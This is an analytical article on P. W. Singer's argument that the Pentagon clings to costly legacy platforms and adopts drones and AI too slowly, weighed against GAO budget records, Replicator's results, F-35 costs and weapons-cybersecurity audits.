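# P. W. Singer's critique of Pentagon legacy platforms and slow technology adoption

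## Who P. W. Singer is and what he argues

Peter Warren Singer (born 1974) is an American political scientist who writes about the technology of war. Since at least 2011 he has argued that the Pentagon spends too much on costly weapons it planned decades ago, above all crewed aircraft and ships, and too little on networks, artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems (drones). In his view, acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon sets requirements for equipment and then develops, tests and buys it, protects established programs for reasons that often have little to do with how they would perform in a war.

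Singer wrote *Wired for War* (2009), a book about military robots, while at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He is now a strategist at New America, another think tank, and a professor of practice at Arizona State University. He and August Cole co-wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China that several of the armed services put on their professional reading lists. According to his website (*Full Site Text*, 2026), he has also consulted for the US military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI.

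Singer also founded and manages Useful Fiction LLC, which produces stories based on documented research and written to influence policy. He and Cole call such stories useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". In *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, Singer and Cole (2025) counted more than 60 partners for this work, including every US military service, and said the stories had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments". Singer's website also lists him as an adviser to Skydio, a drone maker. He therefore earns money from the services he criticizes and advises a company that stands to gain if they take his advice. The money is a good reason to check his claims against sources with less at stake, but it cannot explain where the argument came from, because he set out its core in 2011, before *Ghost Fleet* and the business that grew out of it.

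### What counts as a legacy platform

A platform, in defense jargon, is a vehicle that carries weapons and sensors, such as an aircraft, ship or tank. A program of record is a weapons program with an approved plan and its own line in the defense budget. New technologies usually start without such a line, and many lose their funding between a working prototype and a program of record, a gap people in the defense business call the Valley of Death. In *The Lessons of World War 3*, his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2015, Singer said promising projects die there because they cannot displace "whatever old gear or program, factory, or internal tribe" stands in the way.

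Singer uses "legacy platform" to mean a weapon that planners conceived decades ago and that still has a large budget, even if factories are still building it. The services often use "legacy" only for the older equipment they are replacing, which excludes the F-35 fighter, still in production. Measured from the year planners conceived them, most of the ten largest programs of record were "old enough to vote", Singer told the senators, and a few were older than he was. He worries that a jet conceived in the 1990s will still reflect that decade's assumptions when it fights in the 2020s.

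How long ago a platform was conceived is only a rough measure of whether it is outdated, and Singer's own testimony includes a good counterexample. He praised the B-52, one of the oldest aircraft in the fleet, which the Air Force acquired as a nuclear bomber and later used successfully for close air support (striking targets near friendly troops). A platform's age is therefore reason to suspect that it is outdated, but not enough to conclude that it is.

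### The three barriers

Singer (2011) made an early version of this argument in *U-Turn*, an essay published in April 2011. Generals who had resisted drones a few years earlier were now talking about embracing them, but Singer doubted that they would actually buy them. He named three obstacles, none of them technical.

One was money. The Pentagon was about to request roughly $113 billion for new weapons, about $7 billion less than it had planned a year before, and its research request had dropped from $80.4 billion to $75.7 billion. Drone programs had also relied partly on contingency funds, which pay for wars outside the regular budget. As that money ran out, they would have to compete for a shrinking regular budget with programs that still had years of planned purchases ahead. Established programs have Pentagon offices that depend on them and factories in congressional districts, while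 new ones have only the prospect of jobs.

The next barrier Singer describes is the habit of judging a technology by its first models and uses. Drones had worked well over countries that couldn't shoot back effectively, and skeptics concluded that they would be little use anywhere else. He compared this to the reception of the Maxim gun, the first self-powered machine gun, which Hiram Maxim built in 1884. European officers accepted it for colonial wars but doubted it would work against other European armies, because early machine guns jammed and their black-powder smoke gave away the crew's position. Singer pointed out that smoke gave away riflemen too. Similarly, air defenses that threaten a drone also threaten a crewed aircraft. This is the most useful point in the essay because it makes skeptics compare the new weapon and the old one under the same conditions.

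The last barrier is too much faith in "proven" weapons. Maj. Gen. John Herr, the US Army's chief of cavalry, warned Congress in 1939 against assuming that "the untried machine can displace the proved and tried horse". Singer granted that horses had served about 4,000 years longer than tanks and broke down less. But militaries go a long time between major wars, and a weapon's record in the last one, even if accurate, can be a poor guide to the next.

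Singer wanted the Pentagon to pursue "neither full-scale resistance nor full-scale change" for its own sake. The militaries that had come through such periods well, he wrote, kept some money for new technology even in lean years, as the US Navy did with aircraft carriers during the Depression. They also imagined uses for a technology beyond its first one, ran experiments, and acted on the results.

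### Why he thinks the old must go

The money barrier implies that bigger budgets would leave more room for drones, but by 2015 Singer was arguing that tight budgets should force change. He told the senators that officials instead cite them as a reason not to change, and that simply spending more was no longer sustainable and was not the right answer anyway.

Singer called for disruption, a word Pentagon leaders had picked up from Silicon Valley. He thought they had taken only the appealing part of the idea, because "to be disrupted, the outdated must also be discarded". Amazon pioneered online bookselling, he said, but it also put most bookstores out of business. The services were doing nearly the reverse by committing to mass purchases before they had properly tested a system, which left them with programs "too big to fail" and little freedom to change course for decades.

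In his 2013 essay *Lessons on Defense Strategy from the Interwar Years*, Singer described the people who protect old programs. He wrote of Air Force officers who had flown drones for years and still introduced themselves as F-16 pilots, and said that contractors and members of Congress move faster to defend today's jobs than tomorrow's potential. He also reported that the Air Force had asked to cut its spending on unmanned aircraft by 33 percent, about four times the cut it proposed for the rest of the force, and that a young officer in the drone community was roughly 13 percent less likely than his peers to be promoted to major.

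The Amazon comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is the risk of discarding old weapons too early. If an online bookseller fails, its customers can find another shop. A country that scraps a fleet of ships because it wrongly expects drones to replace them may discover the mistake during a war and need a decade to rebuild. The dispute is over whether this risk is greater than the risk of discarding old weapons too late. Singer recognized the danger of moving too early in 2013, when he warned against "embracing too closely the first generation of the new" and cited HMS *Furious*, the early British aircraft carrier. The British invented this kind of ship but got stuck on poor early designs, while the Americans and Japanese worked out how to use it. His advice then was to spread the bets, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with the demand that the old be thrown out,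 because a military that spreads its bets keeps some of the old.

### The history as evidence

Singer draws most of his support from history, mainly the years between the two world wars. In *What Churchill Can Teach Us About the Coming Era of Lasers, Cyborgs*, Singer (2013) recalled asking each of the joint chiefs, the heads of the US services, which period most resembled the present. Every one named the early 1990s, when the military shrank after the Cold War and lost skills that it later needed in Iraq and Afghanistan. An officer who has the 1990s in mind will try to protect the force from cuts, while the interwar comparison suggests replacing much of it.

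His best case is the British tank. Britain invented it, used it successfully in the First World War, and then ran trials on Salisbury Plain that showed what fast armored forces could do. The army nevertheless held back, largely, Singer told the senators, because full mechanization would have upset the regimental system at the center of its culture. Here the evidence was in hand and the institution declined to act on it, which is just the behavior he alleges at the Pentagon. (Britain was also short of money and had an empire to police, so the regiments are unlikely to be the whole story.)

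The other cases are weaker. Herr failed to stop mechanization. The Army tested tanks in its Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941 and mechanized before it had to fight Germany, so his resistance delayed the Army but did not lose it a war. Singer also suggests that Custer's last stand might have gone differently if Custer had not left four Gatling guns at the fort. Custer thought the guns would slow him down, and Singer gives no reason to think he was wrong. Singer uses the Gloster Gladiator, a British biplane fighter that first flew in 1934, as a lesson in sunk costs, which are past spending that should not affect later decisions. Britain went on to build more than 700 Gladiators although new single-wing fighters such as the Spitfire outclassed them. But the same air ministry was also paying for the Spitfire, so building both looks at least as much like hedging as like stubbornness.

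The machine gun is a mixed case. Singer connects British commanders' slowness to adapt to it with the almost 60,000 casualties their army suffered on the first day of the Somme in 1916. But he credits Germany with adjusting its doctrine to the gun in good time, and Germany lost the war.

A larger problem is how Singer picked his cases. The machine gun, the tank, the aircraft carrier and the fast single-wing fighter all worked in the end, and anyone who knew only these would conclude that skeptics are always wrong. To learn how often skeptics are right, one would also need to look at weapons that never lived up to enthusiasts' promises. One candidate is the electromagnetic railgun, which fires projectiles without gunpowder. In his 2015 testimony, Singer listed it among the "potentially game-changing weapons" just ahead. The Navy later gave up on it, and in 2025 he and Cole said it had done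 so too early. They may be right, but it is hard to see what outcome would count against his theory if a weapon's success shows that the resisters were wrong and its cancellation shows that they were too powerful.

Singer acknowledges that advocates of new military technology have overpromised before. He told the senators that enthusiasts of network-centric warfare overreached in the 1990s when they claimed that linked sensors and computers would lift "the fog of war". Air-power advocates in the 1920s had likewise predicted the end of ground armies, but troops on the ground were still needed. Singer offers these examples as caveats, but they deserve more weight because they are the failures missing from his sample. An article in Military Strategy Magazine gives this history more weight. It takes the doubts that the strategist Colin Gray raised in 1996 about the supposed revolution of that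 decade and applies them to drone warfare in Ukraine.

### The confession of Prisoner R-45

In February 2023 a House Armed Services subcommittee asked whether the Pentagon was ready for future wars. Singer (2023), in *What Would Winning Look Like?*, answered with a short story he had developed with Cole. Its narrator is Prisoner R-45, a disgraced Chinese general who explains to a revolutionary committee, some years from now, why China never managed to take Taiwan. Much of his account praises American reforms. The Americans stopped letting "sunk cost" platforms determine what they bought. They also overcame decades of doubt about drones and used them in cheap, risky swarms instead of as copies of crewed aircraft.

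Thirty recommendations follow the story. In the ones closest to his older argument, Singer urges the Pentagon to keep sunk costs and bureaucratic inertia out of acquisition decisions, to buy a new generation of unmanned systems for air, land and sea, and to avoid drones that "simply replicate the expensive manned systems they are replacing". He also asks for investment in AI to match its growing importance in civilian life, and for a federated data system to go with it. In such a system, each organization keeps its own data and shared software lets the others use it. The general in the story complains that this made American forces smarter in the field and harder to cripple by cyberattack than Chinese forces, whose system was centralized. Roughly two thirds of the list has little to do with what the Pentagon buys, and covers matters such as wargames, alliances, digital literacy and Taiwan's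 readiness to resist.

Singer told the subcommittee that the story was not a "prediction". It doesn't test his argument either, because he and Cole wrote Prisoner R-45 to blame his defeat on the reforms that Singer recommends. But a story like this can show a legislator how a long list of separate measures might together affect an opponent's thinking, which deterrence has to influence.

### Essays since 2024

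Singer still criticizes the same problem, but he now measures it differently and his tone about AI has changed. In *The AI revolution is already here* (2024), an essay for the news site Defense One, he no longer had to persuade anyone that the technology was coming. Ukraine was flying drones designed to pick out and attack targets without human oversight. Israel was using AI systems to choose buildings and people to strike in Gaza, and one of them drew up target lists more than 50 times faster than human analysts. He called for the military to rethink its training, acquisition and doctrine. He ended by insisting that people, not the software, had decided to tolerate a reported 10 percent error rate and more civilian deaths.

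By September 2025, Singer and Cole were comparing some promoters of military AI to the enthusiasts of the 1990s. They said these promoters overlook flaws in the data and forget that adversaries are already working on ways to exploit those flaws. In the same interview, they complained that the US military still sees its major legacy systems as "apex predators" when its enemies have learned to treat them as "prey".

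Singer now judges weapons mainly by cost. In June 2025 he and Robert Neller, a retired commandant of the Marine Corps, wrote in *For 250 years, it's been 'change or lose' for our military* (2025) that too many leaders remain "wedded to the expensive platforms of old". They added that drones should be affordable as well as attritable, the Pentagon's word for cheap enough to lose. Singer made the argument most fully that December in *The awful arithmetic of our wars* (2025), also for Defense One. He compared the cost of American operations with the cost of what they destroyed, and called spending orders of magnitude more than the enemy a "losing equation". His examples of waste include the aircraft carrier and F-35s sent to hunt smugglers' motorboats in the Caribbean, as well as Predator drones at $33 million each. In 2011 he had counted how many of the Pentagon's costliest programs were unmanned,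 but by 2025 he was criticizing expensive drones too.

The change makes his case stronger, since removing the pilot was never valuable in itself. But a cost ratio leaves out the value of what the expensive weapon protects. A $1.6 million missile costs far more than the $10,000 drone it shoots down, but it is well worth firing if the drone was about to hit a power station. Cheap weapons also don't necessarily make for cheap wars. According to *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, taking people off the battlefield will probably make wars easier to start and harder to finish.

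Singer's arithmetic is more convincing about stocks than about prices. In *What is the Chinese military thinking about the Iran war?* (2026), he reused his device from 2023, this time with an imagined memo from a Chinese analyst who is pleased with events. In the memo, the United States has fired an estimated 150 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, from a stock of 190 to 290, and is buying 12 a year. If those estimates are right, replacing the interceptors at that rate would take more than twelve years, regardless of their price.

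Others now make parts of Singer's case. In *What's Holding Back America's Drone Revolution?*, retired vice admiral Whitworth (2026) blames tradition, popular culture and the emotions of military leaders for the slow shift to uncrewed warfare. Culture may be only part of the explanation. Steckler's (2026) Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as its case study and identifies eight bottlenecks, whereas Singer began with three. The Pentagon has meanwhile started to reorganize. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's top leadership.

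## What budgets and program records show

In a 2011 essay, Singer pointed out that none of the Pentagon's 25 costliest acquisition programs was unmanned. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ranking programs by total cost favors expensive ones, and a military could buy thousands of cheap drones without any drone program reaching the top 25. In fiscal 2012, the Pentagon bought 1,211 drones. Large drone programs have appeared since then, but they are still rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, now tracks 104 of the costliest weapon programs. About 60 of them have their own entries in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and four of those entries are for Navy drones: two aircraft, a surface ship and a submarine. Singer now judges weapons mainly by cost, so a short list of costly drone programs isn't necessarily a bad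 sign.

### The price of the F-35

Singer's main example of money already committed was the F-35. Citing GAO, he described a plan for 2,443 aircraft at an average of $112 million each, for a total of $273.3 billion, plus roughly $1 trillion to operate and maintain them. He called these sums a "remaining balance", as if they covered only what the Pentagon had yet to spend.

Singer's total of $273.3 billion looks like the price of buying every aircraft, since it almost exactly matches $112 million multiplied by 2,443, which was nearly the whole planned US fleet. The full program was expected to cost more. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2010) put development and procurement together at $323 billion for 2,457 aircraft, and in May 2011 Michael Sullivan, a GAO director, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a figure of about $385 billion. Development costs probably explain part of the gap, and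 different treatments of inflation may explain some of the rest. If Singer made a mistake, he understated the cost, which weakened his own argument.

He also wrote that he would bet on further cost growth and delays, and he would have been right. According to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026), the Pentagon now expects to pay $536.3 billion to develop and buy the aircraft, up from $485.2 billion in a 2024 report. About $19 billion of the increase is for development, and $32 billion is for procurement, including spare parts and a new radar. The program's estimated lifetime cost fell from $2.06 trillion to $1.93 trillion. Officials credit efforts to save money, but they also now plan to stop flying the Air Force version in 2083 instead of 2088, so some of the saving may come from five fewer years of flying.

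The size of the planned US order has hardly changed through fifteen years of overruns. In 2025 GAO put the planned fleet at 2,470 aircraft, 27 more than Singer's number. GAO reported that more than 800 were in service by June 2026, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s. The stability of the order is good evidence for what Singer called "too big to fail", but it would also be expected if the services and 19 foreign customers still think the aircraft is worth the money.

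### Drone purchases after 2011

Singer's warning that drones would suffer as war funding ran out came true within two years. *Pentagon Drone Programs Taper Off (and New Military Doctrine)* (Aftergood, 2013) quoted a congressional hearing volume that listed purchases of 1,211 drones in fiscal 2012 and 288 in fiscal 2013, and a request for 54 in fiscal 2014.

Between fiscal 2013 and the 2014 request, the number of drones purchased fell by 81 percent, but the request for drone research, development and procurement fell by only about a third, from $3.4 billion to $2.3 billion. The Pentagon was probably buying far fewer small, cheap drones while it kept paying for larger ones and for research.

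Officials denied that they were abandoning drones. At an industry symposium in 2013, Col. Bill Tart, who headed the Air Force's unmanned capabilities division, said that "a rebalance is not a pivot" and that the service would not go backwards. But Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's unmanned warfare director, told the same audience to expect more reductions. The Hill's *Defense industry girds for drone drawdown* attributed the cuts mainly to sequestration, the automatic budget reductions that began that March, though the end of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was also reducing demand for patrols. A Boeing executive who sold unmanned systems gave the symposium's most optimistic forecast, that "these things go in cycles". Spending did recover, but the Pentagon's next big push came a decade later, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

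Sequestration would have hurt drones even if nobody in the Pentagon had favored crewed aircraft. To show favoritism, Singer needs evidence that drones lost more than other equipment did. His best evidence is the lopsided Air Force budget request he cited in 2013, which fits his account but covers one service in one year, just as the wars that had created demand for drones were ending.

### "Old enough to vote"

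Whether most of the ten largest programs were "old enough to vote" in 2015 depends on when one starts counting. Bryan Clark (2024) of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a House oversight subcommittee that the F-35 dates from the end of the Cold War, which would make it well over 18 when Singer spoke. But the joint office that runs the program has held authority over it only since 2001, and counting from then makes it 14. Ships are also hard to date because one name can cover very different vessels. The Navy ordered its first Arleigh Burke destroyer in the 1980s, but GAO's current entry is for Flight III, a much later version.

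Big programs also tend to be old because they take a long time to deliver. In GAO's 2026 assessment, the 43 major programs that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months to do so. A program that takes 11 years to deliver and then stays in production for another seven is 18 years old, even if nobody has held on to it irrationally.

The eleven-year average delivery time is more worrying than the platforms' age because it means a typical weapon reflects a judgment about the enemy that was already a decade old when the first troops received it. Seventeen programs that have yet to deliver expect to take 149 months, and GAO thinks the average will rise further. Eight programs recently postponed tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates, and six more have no current date at all.

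But old designs are sometimes faster to field. The Pentagon has a fast track for programs it wants to prototype or field within five years, and 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. The F-15EX, the newest version of a crewed fighter that first flew in 1972, was one of the programs that went well. It started with mature critical technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. Buyers who want weapons quickly therefore have a reason to choose updated old ones, at least until the new technology is ready.

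The Pentagon does sometimes cancel large programs. The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle, after more than seven years of development, and in November 2025 the Navy cut its planned Constellation frigates from 20 to two. But officials plan to use $2.0 billion to find other work for the frigate's shipbuilder and to train and keep its workers, which fits Singer's account of factories and jobs very well.

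### Replicator

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that a program called Replicator would field thousands of affordable drones within two years and help the Pentagon learn to buy such weapons faster. Replicator was about as close as the Pentagon has come to testing Singer's argument, because it had a powerful sponsor but still had to work through the existing services. Robertson (2025) reported in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that senior officials were describing the program as on schedule in January 2025.

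Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, single-use attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while most attritable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. Hicks had chosen not to give the program its own budget line because she thought using the services' existing money would be faster. The services then required her team to use their existing contracts, and a committee drawn from the military branches chose the aircraft. Two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for the munition. Without a program of record, Replicator depended on the organizations whose habits Hicks wanted to change. Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing, which the services could not have fixed by the deadline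 even if they had cooperated.

A smaller purchase went much better. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a little-known company, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone it had reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Like the F-15EX, LUCAS started from a design that already worked, which suggests that mature technology affects how quickly a weapon is fielded at least as much as whether it has a crew.

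### Whether the money has moved

The Pentagon is putting more money into drones. Its Drone Dominance program offers more than $1 billion in contracts, and the Army's SkyFoundry partnership aims to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years. Funding for crewed platforms has not fallen to offset this spending. The increase in the F-35's estimated acquisition cost alone is about fifty times the value of the Drone Dominance contracts, although the Pentagon will spread that increase over decades. The total cost of GAO's portfolio of the costliest programs grew by more than $50 billion in a year, even though the portfolio had four fewer programs.

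So far the Pentagon has mostly added drones on top of the older programs, which it could do because the whole budget grew. Congress appropriated roughly $1 trillion for defense in 2026, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. The result is close to what Singer rejected in 2015, which was more spending with little discarded. The services have not yet had to make the hardest choice, whether to protect their new drones or their old programs, but they will if Congress refuses the increase. Drones fared badly when the services faced that choice in 2013.

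The clearest case of drones displacing a crewed aircraft is the Army's Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, a scout helicopter. The Army cancelled it in 2024 after spending more than $2 billion, having concluded that drones and satellites could do the scouting and that the helicopter would not survive. Much of the money this freed still seems to have stayed in crewed aviation. Clark cites a Defense News report that the Army would use the helicopter's budget to upgrade its Black Hawks.

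Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on September 30, 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. It is meant to deal with an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. The Pentagon wants to launch the command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The command would give drones the internal constituency that Singer said in 2011 they lacked, but it would not guarantee speed. The F-35 has had a single office in charge since 2001, and Steckler counts more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth under it.

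Spending records are good evidence of what an institution prefers, and Singer is right about much of that. Whether the preference is foolish depends on how the weapons perform in combat, which these figures cannot show. A military could triple its drone fleet and barely change its budget shares, because the drones are cheap. It could also spend half its money on drones and lose if the enemy learned to jam them.

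### Why adoption is slow

Singer attributes his three barriers mostly to people protecting what they have, while Clark blames the assumptions behind the planning. Clark told the House subcommittee that officials had assumed for decades that the United States was ahead and could stay there by building ever better platforms, and that only big programs would bring new technology to maturity. Both assumptions were reasonable in the late twentieth century, but they led planners to fix very ambitious requirements years in advance. Program managers who ran into trouble could then change little except the schedule.

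Excessive ambition explains the F-35 better than Singer's comparison to cavalry generals who resisted new technology. Its planners wanted stealth, computing power and a broad array of sensors in one aircraft that could fly from ships, rough airstrips and ordinary bases, and the technology for this did not exist when they began. The Littoral Combat Ship fits Singer's critique even less well, because the Navy conceived it in the early 2000s as a small warship that would carry interchangeable packages of unmanned vehicles. The officers behind it wanted unmanned systems but asked too much of them too early. Several of the vehicles fell short, and the Navy cancelled them after spending billions of dollars. It bought 35 ships and needed two decades to get its only complete package, for clearing mines, into service.

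GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) offers an explanation close to Clark's: the budget process makes programs secure long-term funding before the Pentagon knows what the military needs. If Clark and GAO are right, replacing a crewed program with an unmanned one would change little unless the process changed as well. Clark would have program managers work with troops on near-term problems and adjust equipment and tactics together. He would keep long-range requirements for crewed ships and some aircraft, so he doesn't share Singer's view that legacy platforms must go.

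Christian Brose takes a position closer to Singer's in *The Future of War*, his testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee. He blames politics and bureaucracy, and he called most of the Pentagon's recent innovation programs "theater" because they had not produced new weapons in quantity. He said that the Pentagon already had the legal authority it needed, and that large numbers of low-cost weapons would take less than one percent of the annual defense budget. Brose is an executive at Anduril, which makes drones and military software, so his industry would profit if Congress took his advice, but Replicator's results support his complaint about theater. His price estimate is awkward for Singer, because one percent of the 2026 budget is about $10 billion, and if that buys a decisive number of drones, the Pentagon can afford them without giving up the F-35.

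Money may not buy that many, though. Brose said the weapons existed or could mature quickly, and that the United States could field them in massive quantities within a few years. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, was much less confident in American factories. US law limits the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". A Ukrainian producer working with a British partner beat every American company in the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition.

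Industrial capacity is one of the eight bottlenecks in Steckler's study, along with technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. His section on culture offers some of the strongest support for Singer. In 2016 Maj. Gen. Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, argued against a larger drone fleet, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

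But Steckler also shows that the military can cling to drones. The Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't handle weather that Apaches flew through, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army kept the project going until 2025 anyway, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, but Congress has repeatedly refused. An unmanned system can become a legacy platform too, once it has a program office and supporters in Congress. Singer's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about institutions that can't stop things they have started than as a claim about pilots defending crewed aircraft.

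Unlike most critics of the Pentagon, Steckler argues that some delays are worth keeping. In 2025 the Pentagon abolished its slow formal process for setting joint requirements, the kind of process Clark had criticized. Steckler thinks this removed a real obstacle, but he warns that without some minimum standards, companies may no longer know what to build.

He would also modernize testing and human oversight rather than eliminate them. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or more to as little as two weeks, which makes sense when a failed drone is cheap and the country is fighting for survival. The same haste with an expensive autonomous weapon could kill the troops who rely on it or civilians it misidentifies. THAAD, the missile defense system, failed tests for years after its builder rushed development, and the Army did not field it until 2008, sixteen years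 after the contract. Requiring commanders to approve the use of force also slows a weapon down, and Steckler considers that delay largely unavoidable as long as commanders are legally responsible for what the weapon does. The Pentagon has been less careful with testing, ordering cuts in May 2025 of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget.

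## Supply-chain and software weaknesses in the novel and in audits

Singer also argues that an enemy could exploit weak software and foreign parts in America's most expensive weapons. He and Cole built the plot of *Ghost Fleet* around this claim. Much of the evidence for it came from the testing office that the Pentagon cut in 2025.

In the novel, a group of businessmen and military leaders called the Directorate has replaced China's Communist Party. With Russian help, it sets out to push the United States out of the western Pacific, beginning with attacks on the systems that American forces use to find the enemy and communicate. Anti-satellite weapons knock out GPS and several communications and reconnaissance satellites. Hackers get a virus into the Defense Intelligence Agency's computers and launch a much larger cyberattack. China then destroys most of the US Pacific Fleet and occupies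 Hawaii.

### The chip attack

In the novel, the attack on American aircraft starts long before the war. US contractors buy parts from suppliers, who buy from other suppliers, and some of the chips come from China with a hardware backdoor, a hidden function that lets an outsider disable or control the equipment. No one notices the backdoor when the chips go into the F-35, and the Directorate activates it when the war begins. In an article based on an interview with Singer, Motherboard put the share of such chips in the military's fighter planes at 70 percent.

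In *Intelligence in Public Media*, a review for the CIA's journal, Stratford (2016) described the result as the loss of communications and weapons across the US military. The defense reporter Matthew Gault wrote in GMA News' *Failure of new US weapons systems may be more than science fiction* that the F-35s barely fly and Chinese fighters destroy them easily. The United States recovers by reactivating ships and aircraft from its reserves, the "ghost fleet" of the title, and by recycling old chips to replace the infected ones.

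Singer and Cole documented the novel's technology much better than its plot. The book has nearly 400 endnotes, and according to Motherboard its scenes draw on Pentagon wargames, technical manuals and real computer breaches. American dependence on satellites, Chinese and Russian anti-satellite programs, and foreign-made chips in new weapons are real, and Singer cited all three to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2015. He and Cole invented the Directorate, the gas field in the Mariana Trench that helps start the war, and a Chinese method of tracking nuclear submarines by the faint radiation they give off. They also invented the most important step, in which one signal disables weapons across the whole military. Evidence that the technology exists doesn't establish that China could hide a backdoor in thousands of parts for years and have it work on command.

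Some readers have mistaken the fiction in *Ghost Fleet* for research. In 2017 Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and now its president, told a party meeting that Indonesia might break up by 2030. He cited a background detail from the novel as if it came from an academic study.

### Why the old ships win

Old ships prove decisive in Singer's novel, which is odd given his criticism of legacy programs. Gault took the lesson to be that "the old planes are the best planes", because China can't jam or hack their simple computers. This contradicts Singer's criticism less than it seems to, since he counts the F-35 itself as a legacy platform. But the United States has a ghost fleet to call on only because nobody followed his advice to the Senate that the outdated must be discarded. The plot supports keeping some old equipment in reserve more than it supports getting rid of it.

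The ships' advantage is that they don't contain the infected chips, and a new ship with trustworthy chips would have the same advantage. One of the novel's heroes commands the *Zumwalt*, a destroyer that the real Navy had not yet commissioned in 2015. The Navy can also prepare for the loss of satellites more cheaply than by storing old warships. Singer told Motherboard that the Naval Academy had started requiring every midshipman to learn to navigate by the stars around the time it created a cyberwarfare center.

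### "Every" or "nearly every"

Singer told the senators that the Pentagon's weapons tester had found "significant vulnerabilities" to cyberattack in "every single major weapons program". The tester, Michael Gilmore, ran the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), but he reported significant vulnerabilities in "nearly every" acquisition program that had an operational cybersecurity test in fiscal 2014. Singer's testimony appears to link to a Reuters story with the correct wording in its headline, *Nearly every U.S. arms program found vulnerable to cyber attacks* (Shalal, 2015).

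Dropping the word "nearly" is a small error. Singer's larger error is describing the programs tested in one year as all major weapons programs. Gilmore's office reviewed cybersecurity test data for 21 systems that year, and one of the programs it tested was an Army personnel and pay system, not a weapon.

A program could also have significant vulnerabilities and still do reasonably well overall. In *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a chapter of the same DOT&E annual report, Gilmore counted 48 programs that had gone through operational tests of any kind. Five had new cybersecurity problems serious enough to lower his assessment and four had known ones, so cybersecurity lowered his assessment of at most nine programs. It isn't clear how many of the others had a thorough cyber test.

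Gilmore's findings were also worse than Singer's summary because his teams could find nearly all the vulnerabilities with novice or intermediate techniques and never had to use advanced ones. In DOT&E's *Director, Operational Test and Evaluation FY 2014 Annual Report* (2015), he listed weak passwords, outdated or badly configured software, and unnecessary network services. Earlier testing could have caught most of these. The findings support Singer's general point about vulnerable weapons, but they also make the novel's attack look needlessly elaborate, since an enemy could guess a password instead of spending years planting chips.

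Basic precautions can work, too. In one 2014 exercise, defenders at US Transportation Command stopped an intermediate-level attack with strong passwords, hardened servers, regular checks of network logs and a quick response. Gilmore called this one of the few times a command had stopped such an attack. A year later, DOT&E reported improvements in several areas but said the Pentagon's missions and systems were still vulnerable.

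The closest real parallel to the novel's satellite attack is the Mobile User Objective System, a network of satellites and ground stations that carries secure messages for Army radios. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported that Navy hackers who tested it in 2015 and 2016 found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, half of which had "a high potential of giving system access to an ...". In 2015, Singer proposed replacing a few billion-dollar satellites with networks of small, cheap ones. That would help against missiles, since an enemy would need to hit many more targets, but it would do little against a software flaw that all the satellites shared.

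### What GAO found in 2018 and since

GAO's 2018 review of weapons cybersecurity covered a longer period than Gilmore's report and reached a similar conclusion. The journalist Sean Lygaas quoted its finding that from 2012 to 2017 testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all weapon systems" under development. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw.

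Officials at one defense agency told GAO they were confident in their systems' security but could produce only a list of controls, with no test results showing that they worked. According to The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems*, GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without enough attention to cybersecurity. Pentagon spokesperson Maj. Audricia Harris replied that the department was "continuously strengthening our defensive posture", as ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Audricia Harris* reported.

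The reply was partly true. GAO found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) that programs were doing or planning more cyber tests during development than earlier programs had. But contracts for three of the five programs it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors only have to deliver what is in the contract. GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to write guidance on this. The Army did so within about a year. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marines, by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO's recommendation. Writing contract guidance requires no new technology, so the delay is good evidence for Singer's view that the obstacles are often institutional.

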